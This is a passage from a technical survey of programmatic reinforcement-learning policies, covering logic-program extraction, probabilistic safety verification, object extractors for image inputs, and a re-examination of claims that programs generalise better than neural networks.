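The policies can be very compact. Akrour and colleagues learned a walking gait for a simulated four-legged robot, which has a 28-dimensional state, with a policy that uses only ten examples. An earlier method built on similar principles used more than 3,000 for a double pendulum with a four-dimensional state. Akrour and colleagues report that their policies match the performance of neural networks on standard control tasks.

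### Rules with probabilities attached

In *Neural DNF-MT*, Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025) train a network whose structure already resembles a logic program. DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, a way of writing any logical condition as several "and" statements joined by "or". The nodes in one layer of the network behave like "and", and those in another behave like "or".

Inputs are 1 for true and −1 for false. An "and" node with two inputs and weights of 6 adds the weighted inputs and subtracts 6. Two true inputs give 6, which the node turns into a value very close to 1. One true and one false input give −6, which becomes almost −1. An "or" node with the same weights adds 6 instead, so one true input is enough to bring the output close to 1. During training, the weights can take any value, so gradient descent works as usual. A final step converts the outputs into action probabilities.

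To extract a program, the researchers remove connections that make little difference and round the remaining weights to −6, 0 or 6. For a deterministic policy, they round both layers and write the result in answer set programming (ASP), a language of if-then rules. For a stochastic policy, they round only the "and" layer, use the other layer to supply probabilities, and write the result in ProbLog, a logic language that attaches probabilities to rules. Each possible combination of true and false "and" nodes gets its own line, so ten nodes can produce up to 1,024 lines.

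One of their tasks is the three-square corridor, in two versions. When the agent knows the number of its square, the extracted program is deterministic: go left on the reversed square and right elsewhere. When the agent sees only whether there is a wall on either side, the program is (notation simplified):

```
only a left wall:  left 0.041, right 0.959
no walls:          left 0.581, right 0.419
```

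The first square is the only one with a wall, so the agent nearly always takes the correct action there. The other two squares look the same but need opposite actions, and the program chooses between the two actions with nearly equal probability. With these probabilities, the agent needs 9.3 steps on average, compared with 9 for the best policy without memory and 3 for the program that can identify the agent's square.

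Extraction reduced performance more in Blackjack. The trained network lost 0.050 per game when it always took its most likely action and 0.068 when it sampled its actions. Rounding increased the stochastic version's loss to 0.099. Randomising brings no benefit here because the dealer can't exploit a predictable player.

The Taxi task, in which the agent picks up a passenger and drops them off at a hotel, was harder. Baugh and colleagues found no settings that let them train their model directly, so they trained it to imitate an ordinary network. In two of ten evaluations of the extracted stochastic policies, some journeys were still unfinished after 200 steps.

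They trace such losses to rounding. In one example, an "or" node has three inputs with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. Rounding sets all three to 6, so a weak reason for an action counts as much as a strong one. The rounded program then selects two actions at once.

A deterministic program is also easier to edit. In Door Corridor, the agent has to turn right and open and pass through three doors. Of 32 training runs, 26 produced a network that solved the task, and 25 of those yielded an ASP program that solved it in the fewest possible steps. The researchers then changed what the agent had to do at the goal. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at the new one. The researchers adapted the ASP program by changing one rule and adding another, then converted it back into a network, which solved the new task without further training.

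The procedure for converting a program back into a network exists only for ASP. Anyone can change 0.581 to 0.5 in a ProbLog program, but no procedure transfers that change to the network. Running a ProbLog program directly is slow, so the researchers evaluated the rounded networks instead. The networks' probabilities match those of the programs to three decimal places.

### From "can it fail?" to "how likely is failure?"

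The stochastic corridor program above can't guarantee that the agent gets out within any fixed number of steps, so we ask how likely the agent is to still be in the corridor after $k$ steps.

With three squares, we can calculate this by hand. We start with probability 1 on the first square and update the probabilities at each step using the two rules. The probability that the agent is still inside is 0.33 after 10 steps and about 0.08 after 20.

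A policy without memory and its environment together form a Markov process, in which the current state determines the probability of each next state. If several actions lead to the same next state, their probabilities add up. The calculation is easy with three states, but a car or a pendulum has infinitely many.

### Grouping states and bounding probabilities

Bacci and Parker handle continuous states by grouping similar ones into regions with flat sides. Their policies are neural networks that assign a probability to each of two or three actions, and these probabilities can differ between any two states in a region. For each region and action, the method therefore calculates an interval that contains all of the probabilities. It uses a mixed-integer linear program to find the highest and lowest raw scores the network can give each action in that region, then converts the scores into limits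 on the probabilities.

The result is an interval Markov decision process, a model with a finite number of groups and a range for each transition probability. The method then assumes the worst. Suppose the policy for a car accelerates with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5 in some group and brakes otherwise. If the chance of failure is at most 0.30 after accelerating and at most 0.01 after braking, the bound for the whole group is

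$$0.5 \times 0.30 + 0.5 \times 0.01 = 0.155.$$

A state in which the policy accelerates with probability 0.2 has a true risk of at most 0.068, but it receives the same bound as the others.

Refinement reduces this waste by splitting groups until no action's probability varies within a group by more than a chosen limit, which was between 0.1 and 0.5 in the experiments. To decide where to split, the software samples 1,000 states in the group and looks for the cut that best separates high probabilities from low ones. A smaller limit gives tighter bounds but more groups.

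The main theorem is that the model never underestimates the risk. If state $s$ belongs to group $\hat{s}$, then

$$P_k(s) \le \hat{P}_k(\hat{s}),$$

where $P_k(s)$ is the true probability of failure within $k$ steps and $\hat{P}_k(\hat{s})$ is the worst case in the model. The proof is by induction. With no steps left, the claim holds because any group that contains a failure state counts as failed. For one more step, each action leads from $s$ to a state inside the group that the model predicts, and the bound for that group is already known to be high enough. The policy's true probabilities lie within the intervals, so the worst case is at least as bad as the truth.

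At this last step, the published proof instead uses the upper end of every interval, and these can add up to more than 1. Using the true probabilities fixes this without changing the theorem.

### How tight the bounds are

The networks were small, with two layers of 32 units for the bouncing ball task and two layers of 64 for the others. The number of steps was usually the largest the method could handle within three hours.

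| Task | Steps | Lowest bound | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a ball bouncing, wide range of starts | 20 | 0 (33 minutes) | 0.63 (30 minutes) |
| Cruise control behind another car | 7 | 0.031 (152 minutes) | 0.62 (29 minutes) |
| Balance a pendulum | 6 | 0.057 (69 minutes) | 0.057 (71 minutes) |

A loose bound can make a policy look much less safe than it is. For the bouncing ball, verification under one setting proves that the policy can't fail within 20 steps, while another setting gives only an upper bound of 0.63 on the same policy's failure probability. The settings differ mainly in the shape of the groups. The looser bound came from rectangles, which limit height and speed separately, and the tighter one from octagons, which can also limit their sum and difference.

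The cruise-control bound of 0.031 may likewise be far above the true chance of failure. The method gives no lower bound, so a high upper bound can mean that the policy is dangerous or that the groups are too coarse.

Some of the looseness comes from a shortcut. The software can replace a new group of states with a larger one that contains it and has already been examined. This saves a lot of work, but it adds states that the policy may never reach. Without the shortcut, the rectangular bound for the ball fell from 0.63 to 0.006, but the run took 91 minutes instead of 30.

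### Building only the states that the policy can reach

Verification doesn't need groups or intervals if the environment has a finite number of states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) builds a model starting from the initial state. It gets the policy's action probabilities in that state, adds every state that an action with nonzero probability can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. If the policy goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to square B with probability 0.2, the model gets a transition to B with probability 0.06. Storm, a program for checking probabilistic models, then calculates the chance of failure.

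The method doesn't depend on the policy's internal structure, so it works for a network of any size. One of the tested networks had 1,024 neurons. The answer is exact for the given model of the environment and can cover an unlimited number of steps. However, the method requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory.

Gross and Spieker also checked a deterministic version of each policy, which always takes the most likely action.

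| Game and event | States, deterministic | States, stochastic | Probability, deterministic | Probability, stochastic | Time, deterministic | Time, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 123 | 496 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.5 s | 11 s |
| Avoidance: collides within the step limit | 625 | 15,625 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.5 s | 1,325 s |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 8,192 | 40,960 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 146 s | 1,313 s |

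In Avoidance, where the agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid, the stochastic policy took almost 900 times as long to check as the deterministic one and gave the same answer to two decimals. In Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects, the deterministic policy never collides, but the stochastic one is certain to collide eventually. Checking only the most likely actions would have missed this. However, the check had no time limit, so the result doesn't show whether the first collision comes after ten steps or ten million.

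In every one of these tests, building only the reachable states still gave the stochastic policy's model as many states as the complete environment. The likely cause is softmax, the usual last step of such a network, which turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly zero. Every action is then possible in every state, so the policy can reach all of them.

### Work since 2024

Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, applied the same approach to policies that run on quantum circuits. These policies are stochastic because measuring a quantum circuit gives a random result, and hardware noise also changes their probabilities. Gross included both effects in the transition probabilities and checked the result with Storm. Most noise made the three quantum policies worse, but a small amount of one type sometimes helped.

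Other recent papers improve the interval models and aren't specific to learned policies. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) generalises these models to get tighter bounds with less computation. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) builds them either from sampled runs or from a limit on how fast the system's behaviour changes between nearby states. With enough samples, each transition is either impossible or has a probability clearly above zero, but the second method can leave intervals that start at zero. Over unlimited time, this matters because a transition that leads to failure may be harmless if it is impossible but can make failure certain if it is rare.

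*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) reports that Storm can now also handle interval models and problems with hidden state. Still, only three of the methods in the main comparison of the survey by Marzari and colleagues cover more than a single decision. The survey lists rare events and the way risk accumulates over long runs as open problems.

### What a program would make easier

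The following is an inference from how these methods work, not a published result. In a tree with fixed probabilities at its leaves, all states in a leaf have the same action probabilities. A verifier that groups states along the tree's thresholds therefore gets a single probability for each action instead of an interval. The same is true of ProbLog rules, as long as the verifier can calculate their inputs. The verifier would no longer need to optimise over network scores or use refinement to narrow the probability ranges.

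The number of possible futures would stay the same. Three actions per step allow 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, sequences over ten steps and about 3.5 billion over twenty. On a small grid, many of these sequences lead to the same state, so a verifier can combine them, as we did for the corridor. In a continuous space, they rarely reach exactly the same state, and merging groups of states that only overlap can loosen the bounds again. A group may also span several leaves after a move, and the verifier then has to split it again.

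Other forms of stochastic program would benefit less. The CartPole formula gives a different probability in each state, so verifying it requires probability intervals, which are easy to calculate. If the angle is between 0 and 0.05 and the angular velocity between 0 and 0.1, the probability of pushing left is between 0.36 and 0.52, and both limits occur at corners of the region. The blended experts draw their actions from a continuous range, so a verifier can't list them and needs a different method.

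### How small risks add up

A bound over six or seven steps says little about a long run. Suppose a policy fails with probability 0.001 at every step, whatever happened before. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one failure is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

To keep the total below 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 0.00001.

The cruise-control result illustrates the difficulty. Suppose, generously, that the car returns to its range of starting conditions after every seven steps, so that the bound of 0.031 applies again each time. Over 1,000 steps there are about 143 such periods, and the guarantee is only that the probability of a crash is at most 0.99, even though the car may be perfectly safe.

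Tighter bounds would help, but writing a zero into the program can remove some risks altogether. If going left and going right around an obstacle are both safe and going straight isn't, a leaf can assign probability 0.5 to left, 0.5 to right and 0 to straight, whereas a softmax network can only make the probability of going straight very small.

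## Symbolic inputs and what is lost with images

Almost every proof described so far is about a policy that receives named quantities, such as engine speed or a ball's position. A camera supplies only brightness values, so another component, usually a neural network, must first convert them into positions and speeds.

### Why programs need named quantities

An Atari screen has 160 × 210 pixels, or 33,600. Tests on single pixels would mean little to a reader, and a decision tree would also need a huge number of them to express a simple idea. For example, "the ball is higher than the paddle" is one comparison between two positions, but with pixels it takes separate tests for all the places where the ball and the paddle might be.

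Properties have the same problem. In the simple version of Pong that Bastani and colleagues verified, the player loses if

$$y = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad |x - x_p| \ge L,$$

where $x$ and $y$ give the position of the ball, $x_p$ is the middle of the paddle and $L$ is half its length. To state this over images, somebody would have to define the set of all pictures in which the ball has got past the paddle. The proof also needs the rules of motion, and those are simple only for positions.

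Named inputs also make a policy easy to change. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, extracted a program for Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots enemies and rescues divers. The reward came from the enemies, so the program rarely brought a diver to the surface. The researchers added one line at the top that sends the submarine up whenever the first diver's x-coordinate is above zero. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. The added line relies on a named input for the diver's x-coordinate, which a policy that tests pixels doesn't have.

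### Where the first programs got their inputs

The simulator calculates quantities such as the car's position on the track and supplies them to the racing programs of Verma and colleagues, so the programs do not need to extract them from images. A real car would have to estimate these quantities.

Bastani and colleagues started from images for Atari Pong. They extracted the position and velocity of the ball, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the player's paddle. They call this a seven-dimensional state, but their list has eight entries. They don't report how accurate the extraction was.

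In a footnote, they defend symbolic inputs as reasonable for safety-critical systems and add that most verification tasks require a symbolic model of the environment anyway. The second point is correct, as the rules of Pong show, but it only explains why the property and the model have to be symbolic. The policy still needs a source for its symbolic inputs. If it receives true positions in the proof and estimated positions in use, the proof is about a slightly different closed loop from the one that runs.

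### An extractor followed by a program

In the usual design, a feature extractor turns each image into a list of objects with their positions, and a program uses that list to choose an action. Many systems also calculate relations between the objects, such as distances, before the program runs.

Atari games are convenient for testing the program because researchers can skip the extractor. *OCAtari* (2023) is a software package that lists the objects in these games, using either the image or the game's memory, which already contains the coordinates. Reading the memory is fast and almost perfectly accurate, but a robot with a camera has no equivalent memory.

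In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) gave their SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents) lists of objects read from the game's memory. Fixed functions calculate distances, speeds and other relations from these lists. A small neural network learns to play from the results, and VIPER then converts it into a decision tree. On nine Atari games, the trees scored about as well as neural policies that played from images, and slightly better on five of them.

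The comparison favours the trees because the researchers removed inputs they considered unimportant and added extra rewards in some games. In Skiing, the extra rewards encouraged the agent to move towards the flags and go fast. The trees trained with these rewards reached human scores, while the image-based policies and the SCoBots trained without them did worse than random play.

INTERPRETER, a method by Kohler and colleagues, also reads its objects from memory and imitates a neural policy. Its trees can test the difference between two inputs, such as the height of the paddle minus the height of the ball. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their neural teachers on six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues describe the other two scores as comparable, but later acknowledge that programs of this size can't match the teacher on Tennis. The teachers seem to have used the same object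 lists, so these scores provide little evidence of how much working from images would reduce performance.

Without the differences, no tree came close to its teacher on the Atari games, even with many nodes. Similarly, when Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees' scores fell on six of nine games, while the networks' scores fell on only one. A network can do the subtraction itself, but an ordinary decision tree has to approximate it with a series of separate thresholds on each input.

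Named inputs don't guarantee meaningful tests, though. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences are easy to understand because they represent things like distance along one axis, but their printed Seaquest program checks whether `Shark_0.y - Submarine_1.prev_x` is greater than 1.24. This subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, and it is hard to say what the result means.

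Other programs use logic instead of thresholds. NUDGE, the method in *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (2023), learns weighted if-then rules about objects and is reportedly competitive with neural policies. People must supply a vocabulary of objects and predicates (relations such as "close to") rich enough to express a good policy.

### Playing from the actual image

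*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) describes a version of SCoBots that plays from pixels. Its object extractor, a neural network, learns to reconstruct each picture from separate objects and a background. It trained without labels on 2,048 short sequences of frames from a random player, using the motion between frames to help locate objects. A clustering algorithm then sorts the objects into types, and a simple tracker follows them between frames. A neural policy learns to play from the relations between these objects, and another algorithm converts the policy into if-then rules.

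The researchers tried four settings per game. The table shows average scores for the setting in which the complete system, with extracted objects and rules, did best.

| Policy and input | Pong (maximum 21) | Boxing (maximum 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Network, true objects | 19.0 | 93.0 |
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Network, extracted objects | 16.8 | 65.0 |
| Rules, extracted objects | 14.4 | 51.8 |
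| Network, image | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Human | 9.3 | 4.3 |

In Pong, the complete system came within two points of the network that plays directly from the image. In Boxing, it fell almost 40 points short. Most of that loss comes from the extractor. With a network as the policy, switching from true to extracted objects lowered the score by 28 points, while switching from a network to rules on true objects lowered it by less than two. Making both changes lowered it by 41, so the rules may be more sensitive to extraction errors than the network. However, each score is an average of only five games, with standard deviations of up to 11 points in Boxing, so the extra loss could be due to chance.

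Testing the extractor by itself did not reveal this problem. It detected and classified objects better in Boxing than in Pong, where it often missed the ball, and the researchers expected it to be good enough for both. A high detection score therefore doesn't show that a program can play well with the detected objects. Perhaps Boxing depends more on the exact distance between the two fighters.

The results also depended heavily on the settings. In Pong, when the researchers used the full set of relations instead of a shortened one, the network still scored 16.8 on extracted objects, but the rules scored −7.6.

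Grandien and colleagues say that their rules are not very interpretable. There are many rules, many of them have long conditions, and when several that recommend different actions apply at once, the system takes a vote. The extractor also outputs only the type and location of each object, so it omits details such as which way a skier is facing, which matters a great deal in Skiing. In that game, it also labelled many of the trees as the player.

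### When something is missing from the list

A program can't respond to anything that its object list leaves out. Kohler and colleagues give the example of Seaquest, where a program whose list omits the oxygen bar can't learn to go up for air when oxygen is low. Extractors also often leave out walls, which they tend to treat as background. According to *OCAtari*, this does no harm in Pong, where an agent can learn the fixed boundaries from experience, but it can cause trouble in the mazes of Pac-Man games.

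An object can also disappear while the agent is playing. The opponent in Atari Pong follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their vertical positions is above 99%. The ball flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle is the more reliable of the two. When Delfosse and colleagues read one of their Pong trees, they found that it relied on the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. They then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing, and the agent's score fell to the level of random play.

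The neural policy that played from images failed in the same way. Maps of its most important pixels had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and didn't reveal the problem. Once the researchers had seen the problem in the tree, they easily fixed it by removing the opponent from the object list and training again, and the new agent could play both versions. VIPER's Pong tree could not have learned to rely on the opponent's paddle, because its inputs didn't include it.

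The list also needs a value for any object that the extractor fails to find. Grandien and colleagues use zero, which is also a legitimate value. A coordinate of zero places the ball at the edge of the screen, and a distance of zero means that the ball is touching the paddle. A program that receives only this number can't distinguish a missing ball from a ball in one of those places. A separate yes-or-no input for "ball found" would remove the ambiguity but make the program slightly longer.

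### Two blocked sensors

Verma and colleagues tested something similar in 2018. They treated two of the car's 29 sensors, engine speed and track position, as defective and blocked them at random during the race. A blocked sensor returned a null reading. The table shows how far each driver got before crashing.

| Track and chance of blocking | Neural driver | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1, 50% | 21 m | 1,976 m |
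| CG-Speedway-1, 90% | 17 m | 200 m |
| Aalborg, 50% | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| Aalborg, 90% | 20 m | 287 m |

The researchers chose these two sensors because the programs depend on them, which should have made the test especially hard for the programs. The network still had 27 working sensors but crashed almost immediately. The result is striking, even though the paper gives no measure of how much the distances varied between runs.

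It is less clear why the programs handled null readings so well. The paper doesn't give the number that replaces a null reading. If it is zero, the acceleration program's output jumps to about 21 when the engine reading drops from a steady 0.40 to 0, then falls to about −20 when the reading comes back. The simulator clips both values to its permitted range, so the car would receive the strongest permitted command and then the weakest. That may average out to tolerable driving, but a good part of the program's robustness would come from the clipping.

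Random blocking is also a mild failure, because a correct reading soon follows. A camera-based extractor is more likely to fail repeatedly in the same conditions, such as low sun, and it may report a wrong position instead of none.

Delfosse and colleagues came a little closer to this. They trained agents on object lists in which 5% of detections were missing and each coordinate had a random error with a standard deviation of three pixels. On every game except Kangaroo, these agents did about as well as agents with clean lists. But they were neural networks that used objects and relations as inputs, and the researchers didn't repeat the test with decision trees.

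### Learning the concepts along with the program

In the systems described above, people or a separate training process determine what the extractor looks for, and the reward has no influence on it. Other methods learn at least part of the vocabulary during training. Grandien and colleagues mention EXPIL, which discovers new predicates so that experts have to supply fewer, and BlendRL, which combines logic rules with a neural policy in case the available concepts are not enough. The neural policy can handle what the rules cannot express, but it is not human-readable.

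INSIGHT, which Luo and colleagues presented in 2024 as an "end-to-end" method, combines a neural object extractor with a policy made of polynomial equations. Kohler and colleagues print its policy for Pong. The policy first calculates four learned quantities, each a power of a long weighted sum of coordinates from the last four frames, then scores every action by a weighted sum of these four. All the original inputs have names, but the learned quantities are just called $t_1$ to $t_4$, and better names would be hard to find.

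Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate four policies for Pong, including this one and the researchers' own. The researchers' policy received the highest ratings for interpretability and trust. Participants rated how well they felt they could follow each policy, but the study didn't check whether they could predict its actions.

Learning the extractor from reward can also make its numbers inaccurate, because training favours whatever values increase reward. Suppose a crude program returns more balls if the extractor reports the ball two pixels lower than it is. Training would then favour the false value, but the number would still be labelled "ball height" in the program. Delfosse and colleagues avoid learned relations for a related reason: learning without human supervision doesn't guarantee concepts that people recognise.

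### How much error a proof can tolerate

A proof about a program remains true when an extractor supplies the inputs, but it is then about the reported state. Suppose we prove that the paddle moves left whenever the reported ball position is to its left. This holds however inaccurate the extractor is. To conclude anything about the real ball, we also need to know that the reported position is close to the real one.

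At the five states that Bastani and colleagues tested, the action chosen by VIPER's policy can't change as long as every reported quantity is within a certain radius of its true value. That radius ranges from 0.5 to 2.8, depending on the state.

For comparison, Delfosse and colleagues used a three-pixel error, based on published detection results. If the radii are also in pixels and the errors are normally distributed, both coordinates of the ball would be within the radius about 42% of the time at the most robust of the five states and less than 2% of the time at the least robust.

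The other inputs make this worse, because small errors in position grow when software calculates a rate of change from them. If $p_t$ is the position of the paddle in frame $t$, the simplest way to estimate its jerk is

$$p_t - 3p_{t-1} + 3p_{t-2} - p_{t-3}.$$

A single position that is wrong by one pixel then changes the jerk by 3 in the next frame, which is more than any of the five radii. The tree may still choose the right action, since the nearest state with a different action may differ in some other input. But the robustness result no longer guarantees it. (Bastani and colleagues don't say how they calculated the jerk, so their own extractor may have smoothed out such errors.)

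Five random states are also far too few to show how robust the whole tree is. Suppose 45% of all states had a radius below 0.5. The chance that five random states would include none of them is 0.55<sup>5</sup>, or about 5%. So the results don't rule out that nearly half of all states are less robust than the worst one tested. Testing more states would give a better estimate of that share, but a guarantee has to hold for every state in some region.

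For a decision tree, such a region is fairly easy to find. Each leaf covers a box, and if the extractor's error is at most $\delta$, we can shrink the box by $\delta$ on every side. If the true state is inside the smaller box, the reported state falls in the same leaf, so the action is correct. But boxes with many dimensions lose volume quickly. If a box is 20 units wide in each of eight dimensions, an error of 1 leaves 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 43%, of the volume. The loss would be smaller where neighbouring leaves share an action.

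### Contracts for the extractor

A safety proof only needs to show that the paddle reaches the ball, even if an error changes the action. This allows for larger errors, but the proof then has to track their effects over time. It also needs a stated limit on the error, which engineers call a contract. For Pong, the contract might be that whenever the ball is on the screen, its reported position is within $\delta$ of the true one.

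The 40-step proof for the simple Pong game could include such a contract. The formula would contain an unknown error between $-\delta$ and $\delta$ for each input at every step, and the solver would search for any combination of errors that loses the game. The formula would still be piecewise linear, so the same kind of solver could handle it, though probably more slowly. The published proof does not include these error terms.

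Single decisions are easier, because a robustness proof already allows for errors of a given size. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, and the verifier checks that no reading within the permitted error makes the robot choose "forward". A successful check proves that the policy tolerates errors of that size, but the size is an assumption about the sensor.

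Testing an extractor can't fully establish that assumption, and even a low failure rate matters over many steps. If the extractor fails to locate the ball in 5% of frames, independently, the contract holds for 40 frames in a row with probability 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13%. Raising this to 99% would require a failure rate of about one frame in 4,000. Real failures probably come in clusters, so fewer games would be affected, but those games would be harder to recover.

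### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Proving that a contract holds for every image requires a description of the images that can occur. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is no established way to model this range mathematically for real cameras. The approach it describes as the state of the art replaces the camera with a generative model, a neural network that learns to produce an image from the system's state.

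If $g$ is the generator and $\pi$ a policy that works from images, the closed loop becomes

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\ \pi(g(s_t, z_t))\big),$$

where $z_t$ is a short list of numbers for everything else that changes the picture, such as the light. The generator and the policy together form one larger network with only a few inputs. A verifier can therefore use the methods it would use for a policy with symbolic inputs, and properties can refer to the state instead of to pixels.

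*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied this to a neural controller that steers an aircraft on a runway from camera images. The proof showed that the aircraft stays on the runway from a large region of starting states, but it covers only images that the generator can produce. If the training images included no wet runways, the generator may never produce puddle reflections, and the proof would not apply on a rainy day. The paper therefore proposes a recall metric for comparing how well different generators cover the real images.

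Verifying image-based policies over many steps still looks difficult in 2026. The main comparison in the survey by Marzari and colleagues includes several tools that accept convolutional networks, the standard type for images, but each checks one decision at a time.

The aircraft controller was a single network from image to action, with no program in it. A system with a separate extractor $E$ would allow a division of labour, although this is an inference from how the methods work and not a published result. A neural verifier would first try to prove the contract

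$$\lVert E(g(s,z)) - s \rVert_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for all } s \text{ and } z \text{ in a given range},$$

which says that no reported quantity is off by more than $\delta$. This involves one image at a time and no sequence of steps, so it is the kind of problem that neural verifiers handle best. An SMT solver would then verify the program over many steps with errors of up to $\delta$ in its inputs. If somebody later edited the program, only the second proof would have to be repeated. Both proofs would still depend on how well the generator represents the real camera.

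## Do programmatic policies generalise better than neural ones?

A policy generalises if it still works on tasks that differ from its training tasks. Researchers often defend writing policies in small languages with short lists of named inputs by arguing that such policies may earn less reward on the training task but should cope better with a new one. Much of the evidence comes from three test problems: racing, the Karel grids and parking. A 2025 re-examination found that, with a few changes to their training, neural networks can generalise about as well as programs on racing and the Karel grids.

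### The original results

Verma and colleagues trained drivers on each of two tracks, then raced each driver, without further training, on two new tracks of comparable difficulty. The programs completed all four new tracks, while the neural drivers crashed on every one, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres.

The follow-up paper on PROPEL, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), repeated the test on more tracks. The neural driver again crashed much more often than the programs, and decision trees fell in between. But the researchers were less confident this time, and wrote that PROPEL's ability to generalise "still leaves much room for improvement".

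Trivedi and colleagues used LEAPS to find Karel programs for climbing stairs on a 12 × 12 grid and escaping from an 8 × 8 maze. They then ran the same programs on 100 × 100 grids, where both scored a perfect 1.00 and no other method scored more than 0.10.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look. One of the networks takes the whole grid as input, so it can't accept a larger grid, and the researchers retrained it from scratch on the larger one. Its score of 0.00 shows that it couldn't learn the large task, but doesn't measure transfer. A recurrent network with the same readings as the programs scored only 0.13 on the small staircase, so it had little skill to transfer. That network did fail to transfer in the maze, where its score fell from 1.00 to 0.04, but VIPER's decision trees, which are also programs, fell from 0.69 to 0.10 in the same maze.

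In *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies That Inductively Generalize*, Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020) trained state machines to drive a car out of a parking space, then tested them in tighter spaces. A tighter space needs more back-and-forth moves, but each move is much the same, so a state machine that switches between two modes can repeat them as often as needed.

The state machines passed every test run on four of six control tasks. The other two were obstacle courses for a simulated quadcopter, where they sometimes collided near the end. The neural policies mostly did well in training and badly in the tests, although they also generalised on Pendulum and Swimmer.

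To help the network generalise, Inala and colleagues added tighter spaces to its training. Its test performance rose at first, then fell as the training task became too hard for it to learn. The state machines had an advantage here because their teacher used a model of the car's physics, whereas the networks learned by trial and error.

### Racing with a more cautious reward

In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025), Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues suspected that the racing programs transferred simply because they drove more slowly. This is plausible because the acceleration program aims for a nearly constant engine speed and reads no sensor that shows the road ahead, so it can't learn to drive at full speed on one particular straight.

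To test the idea, they trained networks with a more cautious reward:

$$\beta V\cos\theta - |V\sin\theta| - V|d|$$

Here $V$ is the car's speed, $\theta$ its angle to the track and $d$ its distance from the middle. The original reward has $\beta = 1$, and the cautious one has $\beta = 0.5$.

The cautious reward penalises speed only when the car is too far from the centre of the track or pointing too far away from the track's direction. For a car that is moving forward and pointing straight along the track, the formula reduces to $V(\beta - |d|)$. If the edges of the track are at $d = \pm 1$, extra speed increases the original reward anywhere on the track, but it increases the cautious one only in the middle half. On the centre line, extra speed starts to reduce the original reward at an angle of 45 degrees and the cautious one at about 27 degrees. The cautious reward therefore encourages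 a car that tends to run wide in bends to slow down.

The table shows lap times on the four new tracks. The first two are for drivers trained on the easy track, and the others for drivers trained on Aalborg.

| New track | Program | Network, original reward | Network, cautious reward | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 | 76% of 13 |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 | 69% of 13 |
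| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 | all 4 |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 | all 4 |

These networks still received all 29 sensor readings, so transfer in racing doesn't require a short list of inputs. It doesn't require being as slow as the programs either, since the networks were 33 seconds faster on Ruudskogen.

The percentages leave out the networks that never learned to drive. Only 13 of 30 training runs produced a network that could complete the easy track, and only 4 of 15 managed Aalborg. Out of all the runs, about a third transferred to each of the two easier tracks and just over a quarter to the harder ones. This matters less to a designer than it might seem, because it is easy to see whether a network completes its training track and to discard it if it doesn't. But four networks are very few. If only half of all networks that learned Aalborg could transfer, all four would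 still do so about 6% of the time. (The programs' record isn't much longer, with three runs.)

A more serious problem is that the figures for the original reward come from the 2018 paper. Rajabpour and colleagues trained the cautious networks with their own settings and didn't train any networks with $\beta = 1$ for comparison. The results show that networks can transfer between these tracks, but training differences other than the reward may also have contributed.

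They also conjecture that if the search found faster programs, those programs would crash on new tracks. Nobody seems to have tested this, although the experiment should be fairly easy to run. The blocked-sensor test from 2018 may also need re-examining, because it compared the slow program with the same aggressive network.

Determinism does not explain why the programs transferred to new tracks in the 2018 result. The neural driver was also deterministic, and it crashed on every new track.

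### Grid tasks with few inputs

The proposed explanation for the Karel tasks was that the networks had too many inputs or an architecture that is hard to train. Rajabpour and colleagues used a small, fully connected network and gave it only the readings available to the programs. These amount to four yes-or-no values: whether the way is clear in front, to the left and to the right, and whether there is a marker on the current square.

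They added the network's own last action as a simple form of memory. On a staircase, the readings can be identical going up and going down, and the last action helps to tell the two apart. The alternating program in the three-square corridor also used its last action as memory.

Each cell in the table gives the score on the small training grid, then on the 100 × 100 grid.

| Task | LEAPS | Recurrent network, same readings | Small network, same readings and last action |
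|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| TopOff (add to existing markers) | 0.81 → 0.21 | 0.63 → 0.15 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| FourCorner (collect a marker from each corner) | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
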